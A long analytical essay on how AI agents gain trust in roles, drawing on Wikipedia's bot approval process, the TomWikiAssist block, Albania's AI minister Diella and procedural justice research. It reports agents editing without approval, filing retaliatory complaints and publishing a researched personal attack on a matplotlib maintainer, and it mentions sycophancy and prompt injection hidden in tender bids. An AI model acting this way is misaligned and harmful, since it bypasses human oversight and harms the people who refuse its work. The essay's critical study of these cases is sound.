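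An AI clerk that loses its notes on earlier decisions may begin to treat similar cases differently, even if it is as skilled as before. Notes can also do harm as they accumulate. OpenAI saw cases in which memory of a user made its chatbot more sycophantic.

If a new operator takes over the contract but keeps the model, instructions and notes, the clerk's decisions will probably look the same in the first week. The evidence about performance therefore largely carries over, but the evidence about purpose does not. For example, an operator that earns a fee for each approval has a reason to revise the instructions. Residents who see only the old name cannot know that anything has changed. An identifier that changed with each version and operator would at least warn them.

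The town can recover part of the lost evidence by running the 1,000 old applications through the new version and comparing the decisions. This takes little effort and would catch many failures, but it tests only for known kinds of error in known kinds of case. OpenAI's tests before the April update had the same weakness. The town would be prudent to also have human planners check a random sample of new decisions for a period, including approvals that made everybody happy.

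Frequent updates limit what any record can show. Suppose the town handles 300 applications a quarter, the operator updates the clerk every quarter, and a tenth of the accumulated record carries over each time. Even if the clerk never makes a serious error, its record will never count for more than about 333 cases, and the upper bound on its serious error rate will never fall below about 0.9%. Less frequent updates would lower the bound but delay corrections. Pooling checked cases with the other ninety-nine towns would lower the bound much faster.

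## How communities and institutions give an agent a role

A new agent has no record in its post, so whoever appoints it must base the decision on something else. Wikipedia's editors approve bots after a trial that they watch themselves. Albania's government made an AI system a minister in 2025 largely on its own authority. Both routes can lead to a lasting role, but they give the people affected different reasons to trust the agent.

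### How Wikipedia approves a bot

The English Wikipedia has let programs edit since 2002, when one called rambot turned census data into short articles about most American towns. Wikipedia's editors call such a program a bot if it needs no human decisions after someone launches it. An AI agent that edits by itself fits this definition, although the rules are older than such agents. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy demands high standards because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption.

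Reviewers of a bot application judge the operator as well as the program. The operator should be an editor in good standing who has experience with the kind of work proposed, and the bot's page must prominently identify the operator's account. The account can be under a pseudonym, because editors only need a history they can read and someone who has standing to lose. The operator has to repair any damage the bot does. Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* explains that editors may close a request early if the applicant lacks experience, since the community expects some familiarity with its norms. Judging the operator seems wise, because their past conduct is some evidence of how they will respond when the bot breaks something.

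The operator must also state precisely what the bot will do, whether it will run automatically, and how often and how fast it will run. Approval covers only that task, and doing it well doesn't entitle the bot to start another. For example, a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs further approval before it removes deleted files, though its operator can make small fixes without asking. Because the task is written down, any editor can notice when a bot goes beyond it, even without understanding the code.

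Some tasks have little chance of approval. Under the policy, unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling mistakes, unless the operator shows that no errors will arise or the community agrees to let the bot run unsupervised. The community has agreed to this for bots that remove vandalism at an error rate that editors accept.

Any editor can comment on a request, but the Bot Approvals Group decides. Its members are volunteers with programming experience whom the community has approved, and they look for sound code and evidence that editors want the task done. Open review brings in people who know about exceptions the operator has missed, but it can fail when few editors notice the request. Agreement among a few people on a quiet page has frequently caused controversy once the wider community noticed, so the policy encourages operators to advertise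 their requests where affected editors will see them. For bots with administrators' powers, the community first discusses whether it wants the task done, and technical reviewers then examine how the bot does it. The operator must show the reviewers any unpublished code on request.

A member of the group then typically approves a short trial. The bot runs slowly enough for people to check its edits, and the operator reviews them and corrects mistakes. A trial can expose unforeseen misunderstandings, but it is too short to establish that the error rate is low. If a bot makes 50 trial edits without a mistake, the rule of thumb applied earlier to the permit clerk gives an upper bound on its error rate of 3/50, or about 6%. The group can extend a trial when problems arise. It can also skip the trial for a simple task, especially if it trusts the operator, and it then relies on that trust instead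 of evidence about the bot.

An approved bot edits from its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and an official of the site flags the account as automated. Other editors can tell from the name that no human considered the individual edit. The flag lifts some technical limits and by default hides the bot's edits from the list of recent changes that volunteers patrol. Editors therefore scrutinize a bot most closely before approval, and later mistakes may go unseen until somebody looks at the article. The operator should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot. A person has to answer complaints, and editors expect prompt, civil answers.

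Stopping a bot is much easier than ending its role. Many bots have a stop button on their page, and any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or outside its terms. Revoking approval requires a discussion, in which editors may impose new conditions instead. A block is easy to reverse, so an administrator who is unsure can stop the bot first and discuss it later. Approval also lapses if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years. Headbomb, an editor whom the policy quotes, compares approval to a driving licence, which even skilled drivers need and which does not entitle them to speed.

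### ClueBot NG and the price of its mistakes

Editors have accepted ClueBot NG under these rules, for example, and it has removed vandalism since 2010. It uses a neural network trained on edits that people labelled as vandalism or constructive. The network gives each new edit a score between 0 and 1, and the bot reverts edits that score above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold by choosing a false positive rate, which is the largest share of constructive edits they will let the bot revert by mistake.

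They discussed that choice with other editors during the bot's second trial. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), Christopher Breneman, who wrote the detection engine, explains that some false positives are inevitable and that people had generally accepted a rate of 0.25% in order to remove over half of all vandalism. Another editor replied that the bot therefore needed a limit on how often it could revert the same person. According to a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot now reverts the same user on the same page no more than once a day, except on pages in a special list.

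By then the operators had lowered the false positive rate to 0.1%. At this setting the bot catches about 40% of vandalism, compared with about 55% at the old rate. The operators' figures come from a random sample of edits that they kept out of the training data, and at least two people reviewed each edit. Further filters, including the daily limit, should keep the real rate of wrongful reversions below 0.1%.

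The bot's false positive rate is the share of constructive edits that it reverts. The editor who asked for the 0.25% limit seems to have misread it, as is easy to do, as the share of reversions that would be wrong. The share of wrong reversions also depends on how common vandalism is. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 edits are vandalism. At the current setting, the bot removes 200 of them and also reverts about 10 of the 9,500 constructive edits, so nearly 5% of its reversions are mistakes. If only 100 of the 10,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would remove 40 of them and still revert about 10 constructive edits, so about 20% of its reversions would be mistakes at the same false positive rate.

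If 10,000 edits included 500 acts of vandalism, the old setting would remove 275 of them and wrongly revert about 24 good edits. The operators' switch to a more cautious setting would leave 75 more acts of vandalism for people to clean up and spare about 14 good edits. Measurement can't settle whether that is a good exchange, because the answer depends on how much a volunteer's time matters compared with the discouragement of someone whose honest contribution disappears within seconds.

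Experienced editors bear the first burden, and they can take part in the approval discussion. The second falls mainly on newcomers, because the bot's filters exempt whitelisted users and those with many edits and few warnings. If the bot wrongly removes a newcomer's first edit, the newcomer can restore it, remove the warning and report the error. But newcomers are unlikely to have had any say in the approval, so the process best protects experienced editors.

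The bot's page names two operators, Rich Smith and Damian Zaremba, and any administrator can shut the bot off in an emergency by changing one page to "False". The team also disclosed that the program collecting training data had produced slightly different data from the one feeding the live bot, which may have made the live bot much less effective. The team corrected this and retrained the bot. Good results on a test sample had not guaranteed good results in live use, and people outside the team could hardly have found out why.

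### The TomWikiAssist case

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent with the account name TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude and used OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. It created several articles, including ones on long bets, constitutional AI and scalable oversight. *TomWikiAssist*, an account of the case in the newsletter The Wikipedian, describes the long bets article as a competent summary that could pass a casual review. The volunteers who check new articles recognised it as AI writing and flagged it on 6 March.

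The agent then wrote on its user page that an AI agent operated the account and that it took responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sources of everything it added. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, it also admitted that it had not applied for bot approval and described going ahead without it as a plausible interpretation of the rules. Chaotic Enby, an administrator, blocked the account because autonomous editing on that scale needs prior approval.

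A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Less than a week later, Chaotic Enby asked there what the agent's purpose had been, in case it was still running. The agent replied at length the next day and, without being asked, gave the full name of the person it said was its operator. During these exchanges, editors tried to halt the agent.

The agent then complained about one of the editors under the heading "Conduct concerns", citing three of Wikipedia's conduct rules. It alleged that the editor had been uncivil by calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and had harassed it by interfering with its part in the discussion. It also alleged that requests for its operator's identity were an attack on a private individual, although it had already volunteered a name. Because the block kept it off the noticeboard for such disputes, it asked any uninvolved editor to consider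 filing the complaint on its behalf. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

In a blog post of 12 March, "The Interrogation", the agent accepted that the block was fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and it did not mention its own complaint. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its protest that it had chosen the articles itself and that its edits "cited verifiable sources". The agent also posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

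Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial company. According to Gizmodo, he said that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to editors' efforts to find out who he was. He had let the agent pick its topics, and nobody reviewed its edits before it made them. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* says he acknowledged that he might have suggested writing about the episode, so it is unclear how much of the public protest was the agent's idea. One editor thought this made no practical difference, because Wikipedia would have to respond in the same way to a human pretending to be an agent. The operator is responsible under the bot policy in either case, which supports this view.

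### Why disclosure and cited edits did not suffice

The agent's disclosure came too late to replace an application. Volunteers had already spent time detecting the agent, and its articles were already in the encyclopedia. An application would have given them a description of the task before the first edit and a trial during which they could easily stop the agent.

TomWikiAssist's promise to take responsibility was also empty in the sense that matters to editors. Under the bot policy, responsibility means repairing damage, answering questions and risking one's own standing. TomWikiAssist could do some of the repairing and much of the answering, but it had not built up any standing that it would want to keep. The rule against operators replying through a bot's account suits this case well, even though its drafters were thinking of simpler programs. When editors asked for an explanation, the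 bot itself replied, and the person who could have changed its conduct stayed out of the discussion.

The name the agent gave did not make up for that. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other users' identities, and editors could not tell whether the name was right or invented. A pseudonymous account with years of edits would have been more useful to them.

A citation shows that a source exists, but someone still has to read the source to learn whether it supports the sentence. An agent can add citations faster than volunteers can check them. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that administrators were receiving more and more complaints about text from large language models (LLMs) and that editors were being overwhelmed. Even if all of the agent's citations had been sound, editors would have had to check many of them to find out.

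Jacobs has a better argument than his critics admit. By The Wikipedian's account, the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. An application would also probably have failed, because a policy that bars bots from correcting spelling without supervision is very unlikely to let one choose subjects and write whole articles. Wikipedia's process can admit an agent with a narrow, checkable task, but it has no obvious place for an agent as a general contributor.

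That is still a poor reason to skip the process. If the community has no route for such an agent, creating one is up to the community. Its editors had decided a closely related question four months earlier. Willison (2025) reproduces the guideline of 24 November 2025, under which nobody should use LLMs to generate new articles from scratch. An editor who broke it would also have had articles removed, whether or not they had citations.

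### The guideline of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, editors replaced that rule with a broader one, which prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. The new rule extends the ban from new articles to existing ones (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Its two exceptions allow editors to use an LLM to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, and to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

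Futurism gives the count as 40–2, while other reports give 44–2. Adair mentions more than 40 editors and overwhelming support, which fits either figure. The difference matters little because Wikipedia settles such proposals by consensus, and the numbers only indicate how strong the consensus was.

Chaotic Enby proposed the guideline with help from a group of volunteers who clean up AI-generated text (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper). Editors had previously been too divided to agree on such a rule, but Chaotic Enby said that cautious optimism had since turned to worry. Chaotic Enby also told Adair that an agent can run all day and cause more disruption than any human editor could, even one using an LLM.

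That argument concerns workload, and better tools could weaken it. Wikipedia already has a filter, introduced in December 2025, that logs edits that may contain AI-generated text. Since September 2026, its editing software has also warned people who paste text with traces of a chatbot. But Barkeep49, an experienced editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care about having people write their content. Neither better tools nor a perfectly accurate agent would address that concern. A community that refuses an agent on such grounds does not necessarily distrust it, and may instead have decided what kind of community it is.

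The guideline against LLM text applies no matter who submits the text, and the bot policy covers automated editing of any kind. ClueBot NG doesn't write articles, so the guideline doesn't affect its role. An agent like TomWikiAssist now breaks both rules. Neither rule helps much against an agent that hides what it is. On 19 March, editors reported a likely example, an account called HermeneuticMind, for making LLM-generated edits through disguised connections and ignoring warnings.

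### Open-source projects

Open-source software projects face a similar problem. Strangers propose changes to the code, usually as a "pull request", and volunteers decide whether to accept them. AI has made it very easy to produce a plausible pull request. OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map of the world, has been discussing what to do about pull requests that took their senders no effort.

Norman (2026) found in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?* that most AI pull requests pass the project's automated tests, so rejecting the ones that fail would still leave most of them to review. Like citing sources on Wikipedia, passing the tests is worth something, but a volunteer still has to judge whether the change is good. Norman also notes that an AI policy is written for humans, unlike instructions for agents, and that the people who make the least effort are the least likely to read either.

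The same gap came up in September 2026 in the discussion of *Add AI policy* (2026), a proposed rule for Bitcoin developers. A commenter pointed out that people can read a policy, but an AI tool working for a contributor may not have read it, and asked whether Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, should add guidance for the tools. This would help with agents that follow instructions they find. But an operator could tell an agent to ignore those instructions, so a project would still need a rule that binds the operator.

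Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, has gone further and excludes some agents for what they could do. At its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), staff reaffirmed that the network should ban agent software that can even theoretically "wander", citing earlier cases in which agents had caused trouble for their administrators. They plan to reconsider their LLM policy in January 2027.

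Banning a capability is easier than judging an agent's conduct, because nobody has to wait for harm or measure an error rate. But a ban excludes well-behaved agents along with reckless ones. Wikipedia's bot process is more precise, but it needs volunteers to read applications and watch trials. A project with three maintainers may not have those volunteers, so a ban is probably the reasonable choice there.

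### Diella, from help desk to cabinet

Albania took the other route with a system called Diella. AKSHI, the government's digital services agency, introduced it in January 2025 as a text chatbot on eAlbania, the state's online portal, where it directed people to the service they needed. Microsoft worked with AKSHI and supplied OpenAI's language models through its cloud platform, while AKSHI designed the workflows and scripts that guide the answers. OpenAI is thus the models' developer, AKSHI the operator and the Albanian state the host.

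A second version added speech and an animated woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in the north. By mid-2025 Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents and nearly 1,000 services. The portal's existing software still produced the documents, so these figures are evidence that Diella could point people to the right form, but little evidence of how good its judgement was.

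In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama brought Diella into his cabinet as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. He said it would help make public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, "100% free of corruption". Before its appointment, Diella had worked on the portal. The government planned to transfer responsibilities for tenders to it gradually, as part of anti-corruption reforms connected with Albania's bid to join the European Union. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning AI assistants for members of parliament, whose work would also be different from judging bids. Diella still held its ministerial title in autumn 2026.

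Diella's legal basis as a minister is weaker than the title suggests. A presidential decree authorised Rama to oversee the creation and operation of a virtual minister. On a natural reading, this makes him responsible for whatever Diella does, much as a bot's operator is responsible for its edits.

Parliament had little chance to examine the arrangement. On 18 September, when it was due to debate the new cabinet and its programme, Rama played a video of Diella's avatar giving a speech. Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the customary debate. Eighty-two Socialist members voted in favour, and the opposition did not take part. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party in parliament, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a façade that hid the government's thefts.

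The constitutional question underlying the protest is whether software can hold an office whose occupant must answer to parliament. Members can question a human minister, who may lose the post, a reputation or even liberty over the answer. Diella's avatar can deliver an answer but has none of these to lose. If the decree leaves the powers of the office with Rama, the title has no legal effect and mostly advertises the reform. If it gives real powers to Diella, parliament has a minister it cannot hold to account. The opposition has grounds for complaint in both cases, but much more serious ones in the second.

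Another dispute concerns Diella's avatar, which has the face and voice of the Albanian actress Anila Bisha. She agreed to this for the eAlbania portal until December 2025, and has since sued over the use of her likeness and voice. Agreeing to greet people on a government website is different from agreeing to be the face of a politically contested minister. Viewers who like or recognise an avatar's human face may also trust the system more than its conduct justifies.

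### Whether an agent that takes no bribes makes procurement honest

Rama's promise rests on the argument that officials rig tenders because companies pay them to, and that the rigging will stop if an AI system decides the tenders, because it has no use for money and so nobody can bribe it.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for one stage of the process, the scoring of bids. An official who scores bids in private can add a few points for a friend, and an agent that applies published criteria to every bid and records each step would make that harder. Erjon Curraj, writing in *Balkan Insight* shortly after the appointment, accepted that standard criteria and digital trails could reduce officials' discretion, but he also warned of accountability gaps, damage to due process and cybersecurity failures.

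But before an agent scores the bids in a tender, somebody has decided what to buy, which companies may compete and how much each criterion counts. The invented town might use an agent to choose a supplier for a school boiler. Firm A bids €100,000 and has six years' experience, and Firm B bids €120,000 and has ten. The agent gives the best firm on each criterion 100 points and the other a proportionate share, so A gets 100 for price and 60 for experience, while B gets about 83 and 100. If price counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 92 points to about 87. If price and experience count equally, B wins by about 92 to 80. The agent scores the bids honestly in both cases, so a company that wanted to win by bribery would bribe whoever sets the weights.

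Whoever selects the data has similar power. If the file on Firm B omits a contract that the firm abandoned halfway, the agent will overrate the firm's experience, and the agent's log will show a correct calculation based on incomplete data. In Albania, AKSHI designs the workflows and scripts that shape Diella's answers. Unless someone outside the agency can inspect them, transferring a decision from ministry officials to Diella shifts at least some of the opportunity for corruption to the people who maintain Diella.

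The power to override an agent can also be abused. Suppose three firms are equally likely to win a tender, and an official who favours one of them can cancel the result and rerun the tender up to twice on some pretext. If each run is independent and the official cancels whenever the favourite loses, the favourite's chance of winning rises from 33% to about 70%, even though nobody has altered the agent or overruled its ranking. Removing the power to cancel would be dangerous too, because the agent will sometimes be wrong. A better safeguard is to make every cancellation public, with the official's name and reasons.

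Bidders can also try to influence the agent directly. A company might hide instructions to the model in its bid or learn by trial and error which phrases earn high marks. The result is the same as if the company had paid a bribe. Like the permit clerk's misreading of a clause, the agent's mistake could recur in every tender until somebody noticed.

An AI agent has no wish for money, which rules out one kind of bribe at one stage of a tender but doesn't make the tender trustworthy. Whether corruption falls overall depends on the people who choose the data, set the criteria and have the power to cancel, and on whether a losing bidder can find out what they did. A government could let bidders rerun the scoring on the published inputs, which would give a sceptical company a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on trusting the prime minister.

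### Trust borrowed from whoever appoints the agent

When an authority appoints an agent, people who have never dealt with it may trust it on the authority's word, much as they trust an unfamiliar engineer because of her profession. This trust should not exceed their trust in the authority, and people who don't already trust the authority won't gain it. Diella's appointment gives Albanians who think Rama's government is honest some reason to trust the agent, but it gives those who share Bardhi's opinion a reason to be suspicious. Where people disagree bitterly about whether the government is corrupt, an anti-corruption agent that depends on the government's word will be least convincing to citizens who distrust the government, and those are the citizens it most needs to convince.

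A profession earns this kind of trust by testing candidates at the work they will do. Wikipedia's steps can be used to judge roughly how far Diella's appointment did the same. Diella has an identifiable operator and a responsible politician, and everybody knows that it is an AI. Its task was much less definite, since bidders cannot tell from a plan to transfer procurement gradually which decisions Diella will make next month. Public review amounted to a vote after 25 minutes of uproar. Diella's time on the portal tested whether it could guide people to services, not whether it could judge tenders. That is weak evidence for the ministerial role, just as a clean record on fences is weak evidence that the permit clerk should approve load-bearing walls. The person with the clearest authority to stop Diella has also staked his reputation on it.

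The government could have avoided most of this by having Diella score past tenders, publishing the scores alongside the original decisions, and letting auditors and opposition members look for errors before it gave Diella any real contracts to handle. An appointing authority can use peer review methods like these and still keep its power to appoint.

A weakness of peer admission is that it depends on peers who suffer the consequences of a bad decision. Wikipedia's editors are careful about bots partly because they clean up after them. The invented permit clerk has few such peers. Residents suffer from its mistakes, but they have no approvals group, and most of them will deal with it only once or twice. The town has to appoint the clerk, and residents will at first trust it mostly because they trust the town. The town could still ask builders, neighbours and a few past applicants to help choose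 the trial cases and look at the results. Some of them will remember applications that went badly, which the planning office might prefer to leave out.

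## How an agent's treatment of individuals affects trust

Residents who deal with the invented town's AI permit clerk only once or twice judge it by how it treated them and by what they hear about how it treated others. This can be good evidence, but a resident may draw two quite different conclusions from it, one about what the town thinks of people like her and the other about how the clerk will treat the next applicant.

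### Why one case matters to everyone else

When an official hears people out and properly explains a refusal, they learn that the institution considers their case worth attention. If the official brushes them off, they learn the opposite, even if the decision is correct. Others like them can draw the same conclusion. For example, a newcomer who hears that the clerk ignored another newcomer's documents learns something about how the town regards newcomers.

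How an agent treats one person is evidence of how it treats others in similar situations. A human clerk who snaps at an applicant may have slept badly, but an AI clerk's rudeness will probably recur under similar conditions. Suppose an AI clerk handles 1,200 applications a year and talks down to the 5% of applicants who write in broken English. That is 60 people a year in one town, and 6,000 if the same clerk serves a hundred such towns. Each of them may think it was an isolated incident, so a town that receives one such complaint should search the logs for similar conversations.

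Language models vary their answers, so a single rude message may be a rare accident. Good treatment is harder to generalise from, because a resident whom an AI clerk treats well learns little about how it treats people who write differently or live in a poorer district. She can't tell from her own case whether the clerk is even-handed, but the town can test this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or address.

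An AI clerk can be polite to everyone and still treat some people unfairly. If it politely asks only residents of one district for extra documents, it may insult nobody, but anyone from that district who knew of the policy would have reason to distrust the clerk.

### Procedural justice

The psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave the best-known account of how treatment affects people's sense of their standing. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), they argued that people care how an authority reaches its decisions partly because a fair procedure is more likely to give them what they want, but also because they infer from the procedure whether the group the authority represents values them as members.

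Tyler's main early evidence came from Chicago, where his team interviewed 1,575 residents about the police and the courts and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People's acceptance of these authorities depended more on how fair they thought the procedures were than on whether they got the result they wanted. In later work, Tyler usually named four elements of a fair procedure: a chance to be heard (or "voice"), neutrality, respectful treatment and trustworthy motives.

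An experiment that Lind published with Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley in 1990 isolated the first element, being heard. An experimenter set students a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on it, some only after the decision was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. This supports the idea that being heard matters in itself. It also means that an authority can seem fairer by listening, even if nothing it hears affects the decision.

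Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. In surveys like Tyler's, people who already trust the police may remember an encounter as fairer than it was. Randomised trials avoid that problem, but two of them had conflicting results. In Queensland, Australia, police officers at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script built on the four elements, and drivers there viewed the police more favourably than drivers at ordinary stops did. When researchers adapted the trial for Scotland, drivers were less satisfied with officers given the new instructions. An AI clerk's courtesy also comes from instructions and training, so a town can't assume that adding considerate phrases will make residents feel respected.

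### How the permit clerk should refuse

Suppose the clerk refuses permission for a porch because one corner would stand 1.2 metres from the boundary and the code requires 1.5. A notice reading only "Refused: clause 14" would be correct, and lawful in many places, but it would fail on most of Tyler's elements.

Before it decides, the clerk should give the applicant a voice by telling her that the drawing appears to break the boundary rule and asking whether the measurement is right and whether anything about the site matters. Her answer must be able to change the result. If she sends a surveyor's plan showing 1.6 metres, the clerk should approve the porch. If she raises something the clerk has no authority to weigh, such as her husband's wheelchair, it should pass the case to a planner who does. Inviting comments that cannot affect the decision would exploit the effect that Lind and his colleagues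 found.

To be neutral, the clerk must apply the rule to her as it does to everyone else, and let her see this. It can quote the clause, state the measurement it used and point to published decisions on similar porches. These reasons must be the ones that produced the refusal. Language models can write a plausible justification for almost any decision, even one they made for other reasons, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of neutrality. The town can test the clerk by giving it a copy of the application with the cited fact changed and checking whether the decision changes. If the clerk still refuses the same porch at 1.6 metres, its distance from the boundary was not the real reason.

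Respect depends partly on tone and partly on whether the clerk treats the applicant's time and plans as important. In a respectful refusal, the clerk would tell her that a porch 30 centimetres narrower would pass, that she can resubmit without a second fee, and which planner hears appeals and until what date. The clerk would not praise her design, because praise does not help someone who has just lost her builder.

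Trustworthy motives are the hardest element to transfer to an agent. A resident dealing with a human official asks whether the official is trying to do right by her, but with the AI clerk she can more usefully ask what goals the town and the software company have given it. If the company earns more when the clerk closes cases quickly, she has reason to suspect a quick refusal, however kindly worded. She would learn more about motives from the clerk's instructions and the terms of the contract, if they were published, than from the clerk's assurances that it cares.

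### Whether people think an AI can treat them fairly

Yasseri and colleagues recount that experiments since the 1990s have found that people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers, even when they know they are dealing with machines. It is less clear whether people see a machine's conduct as respect.

Most experiments that asked directly about fairness are now old. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee had participants read about four management decisions and told them that either a person or an algorithm had made each one. For mechanical tasks, such as scheduling shifts, participants judged the two about equally fair. For hiring and evaluating employees, which they thought required human skills, they considered the algorithm less fair and trusted it less. The same year, Reuben Binns and colleagues described automated decisions to participants and varied the style of the explanation. Some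 participants objected that a system had reduced a person to a percentage. The style of explanation affected their sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles, but a resident usually sees only one.

Both studies used written scenarios about systems that could not hold a conversation, and the participants had nothing of their own at stake. An AI clerk that answers follow-up questions could seem fairer than those systems did, or more annoying. Lee's division between kinds of task has more support, since the pooled experiments described earlier show a similar one.

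In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, although the advantage shrank when recipients thought an AI had written the reply. So a machine can provide at least part of the psychological benefit of having a voice, whether or not anyone at the town hall has listened.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

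In February 2026 an AI agent treated Scott Shambaugh badly after he refused its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts that he helps maintain as a volunteer. The agent's account, crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, had sent the change on about 10 February. Willison (2026) noted that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, a hint that it ran on OpenClaw, which also ran TomWikiAssist.

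The change replaced one way of stacking columns of numbers with a faster one in three places. The agent measured a 36% cut in the operation's time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request without a technical review and wrote that the task was for human contributors. To limit the burden on its volunteers, the project requires a human behind every code contribution, and its policy prohibits autonomous agents. It had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer describing and benchmarking the improvement than he would have needed to make it, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

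The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it on the closed request. The post accused Shambaugh by name of insecurity and of protecting a little fiefdom. A second post, *Two Hours of War*, signed Rathbun (2026), listed the steps the agent had taken. The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven accepted changes that made the code faster. It decided to present him as a hypocrite because the project had accepted his 25% improvement but closed the agent's 36% improvement. The lessons it recorded included "Research is weaponizable".

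The agent apologised within the same three days. In the apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, it conceded that the attack was "personal and unfair", that maintainers have good reasons for setting limits, and that the right response to a decision that seems wrong is to ask for clarification. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

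Shambaugh had the impression that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The post probably persuaded people because it used the language of procedural justice. In it, the agent complained that nobody had reviewed the code, and that the maintainer had judged the contributor by its identity and applied a different standard to himself. TomWikiAssist's complaint against a Wikipedia editor took a similar form.

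The agent's complaint that the maintainer was not neutral fails. Neutrality means treating like cases alike, and Shambaugh's earlier changes were different because he had not taken a task reserved for beginners. It also matters who does such a task, because beginners can no longer practice on it once an agent has completed it. The agent's complaint about explanation is slightly stronger, since the closing comment was brief and a fuller one might have helped onlookers. But volunteers would lose the time the policy was meant to save if they had to write a full explanation for every automated request.

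The news site Ars Technica then added to the harm by publishing an article about the episode with AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considered this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to repair, but he had no similar leverage over the agent.

### The operator and the personality file

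The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. According to the operator, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work, and then mostly left it alone. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually gave answers like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally.

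The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but did not explain why the agent ran for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session to learn what character to adopt. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, not to let humans or AI bully it, and to champion free speech. Its only real rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

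Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. People who want a model to misbehave often need elaborate tricks to get around its safeguards, and this file contains none. It doesn't mention revenge, but it describes disagreement as bullying and tells the agent to push back, without saying who has the authority to refuse its work. A new employee with the same instructions would probably still know not to publish an attack on the first person who rejected their work, but the operator had left that to the agent's judgement.

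The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had been added, but suspected that some of them appeared after the agent spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If a town let an AI permit clerk edit its own instructions, the town might also be unable to say who had decided how the clerk should treat people.

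### Who decided to attack

Shambaugh has published odds for three explanations:

- 75% that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the operator did not instruct it to write the post, review it or approve it.
- 20% that the operator directed the attack, or saw it coming and let it go ahead.
- 5% that a human wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand, while posing as an agent.

Within the 75%, he distinguishes the possibility that an operator wrote a combative file from the possibility that the agent made its own file combative by editing it. He gives no separate odds for the two and thinks the truth most likely lies in between.

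His evidence for autonomy starts with the account's activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack was published eight hours in. The research and long posts appeared too quickly to be a person's work, and they contained invented facts. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling. The operator's statement is written quite differently from the agent's posts, with spelling mistakes and a wandering argument.

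Most of this evidence counts against the third explanation and helps much less in deciding between the first two. An operator who sent one short message in the eighth hour, telling the agent to hit back, would have left the same record of activity. The main evidence against such a message is the word of the anonymous operator, who has an obvious interest in denying it. Shambaugh lists this weakness. His 75% is a reasonable judgement, but someone who gave the operator's word less weight could move 20 percentage points from the first explanation to the second without contradicting anything on the public record.

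No outsider has verified who the operator is, whether the agent was using the published file that night, who wrote the file's most aggressive lines, or what messages the operator and agent exchanged. The agent published a copy of the file that matches except that the last several lines are missing, but the operator could have arranged that. It is also unknown which company's model wrote the attack.

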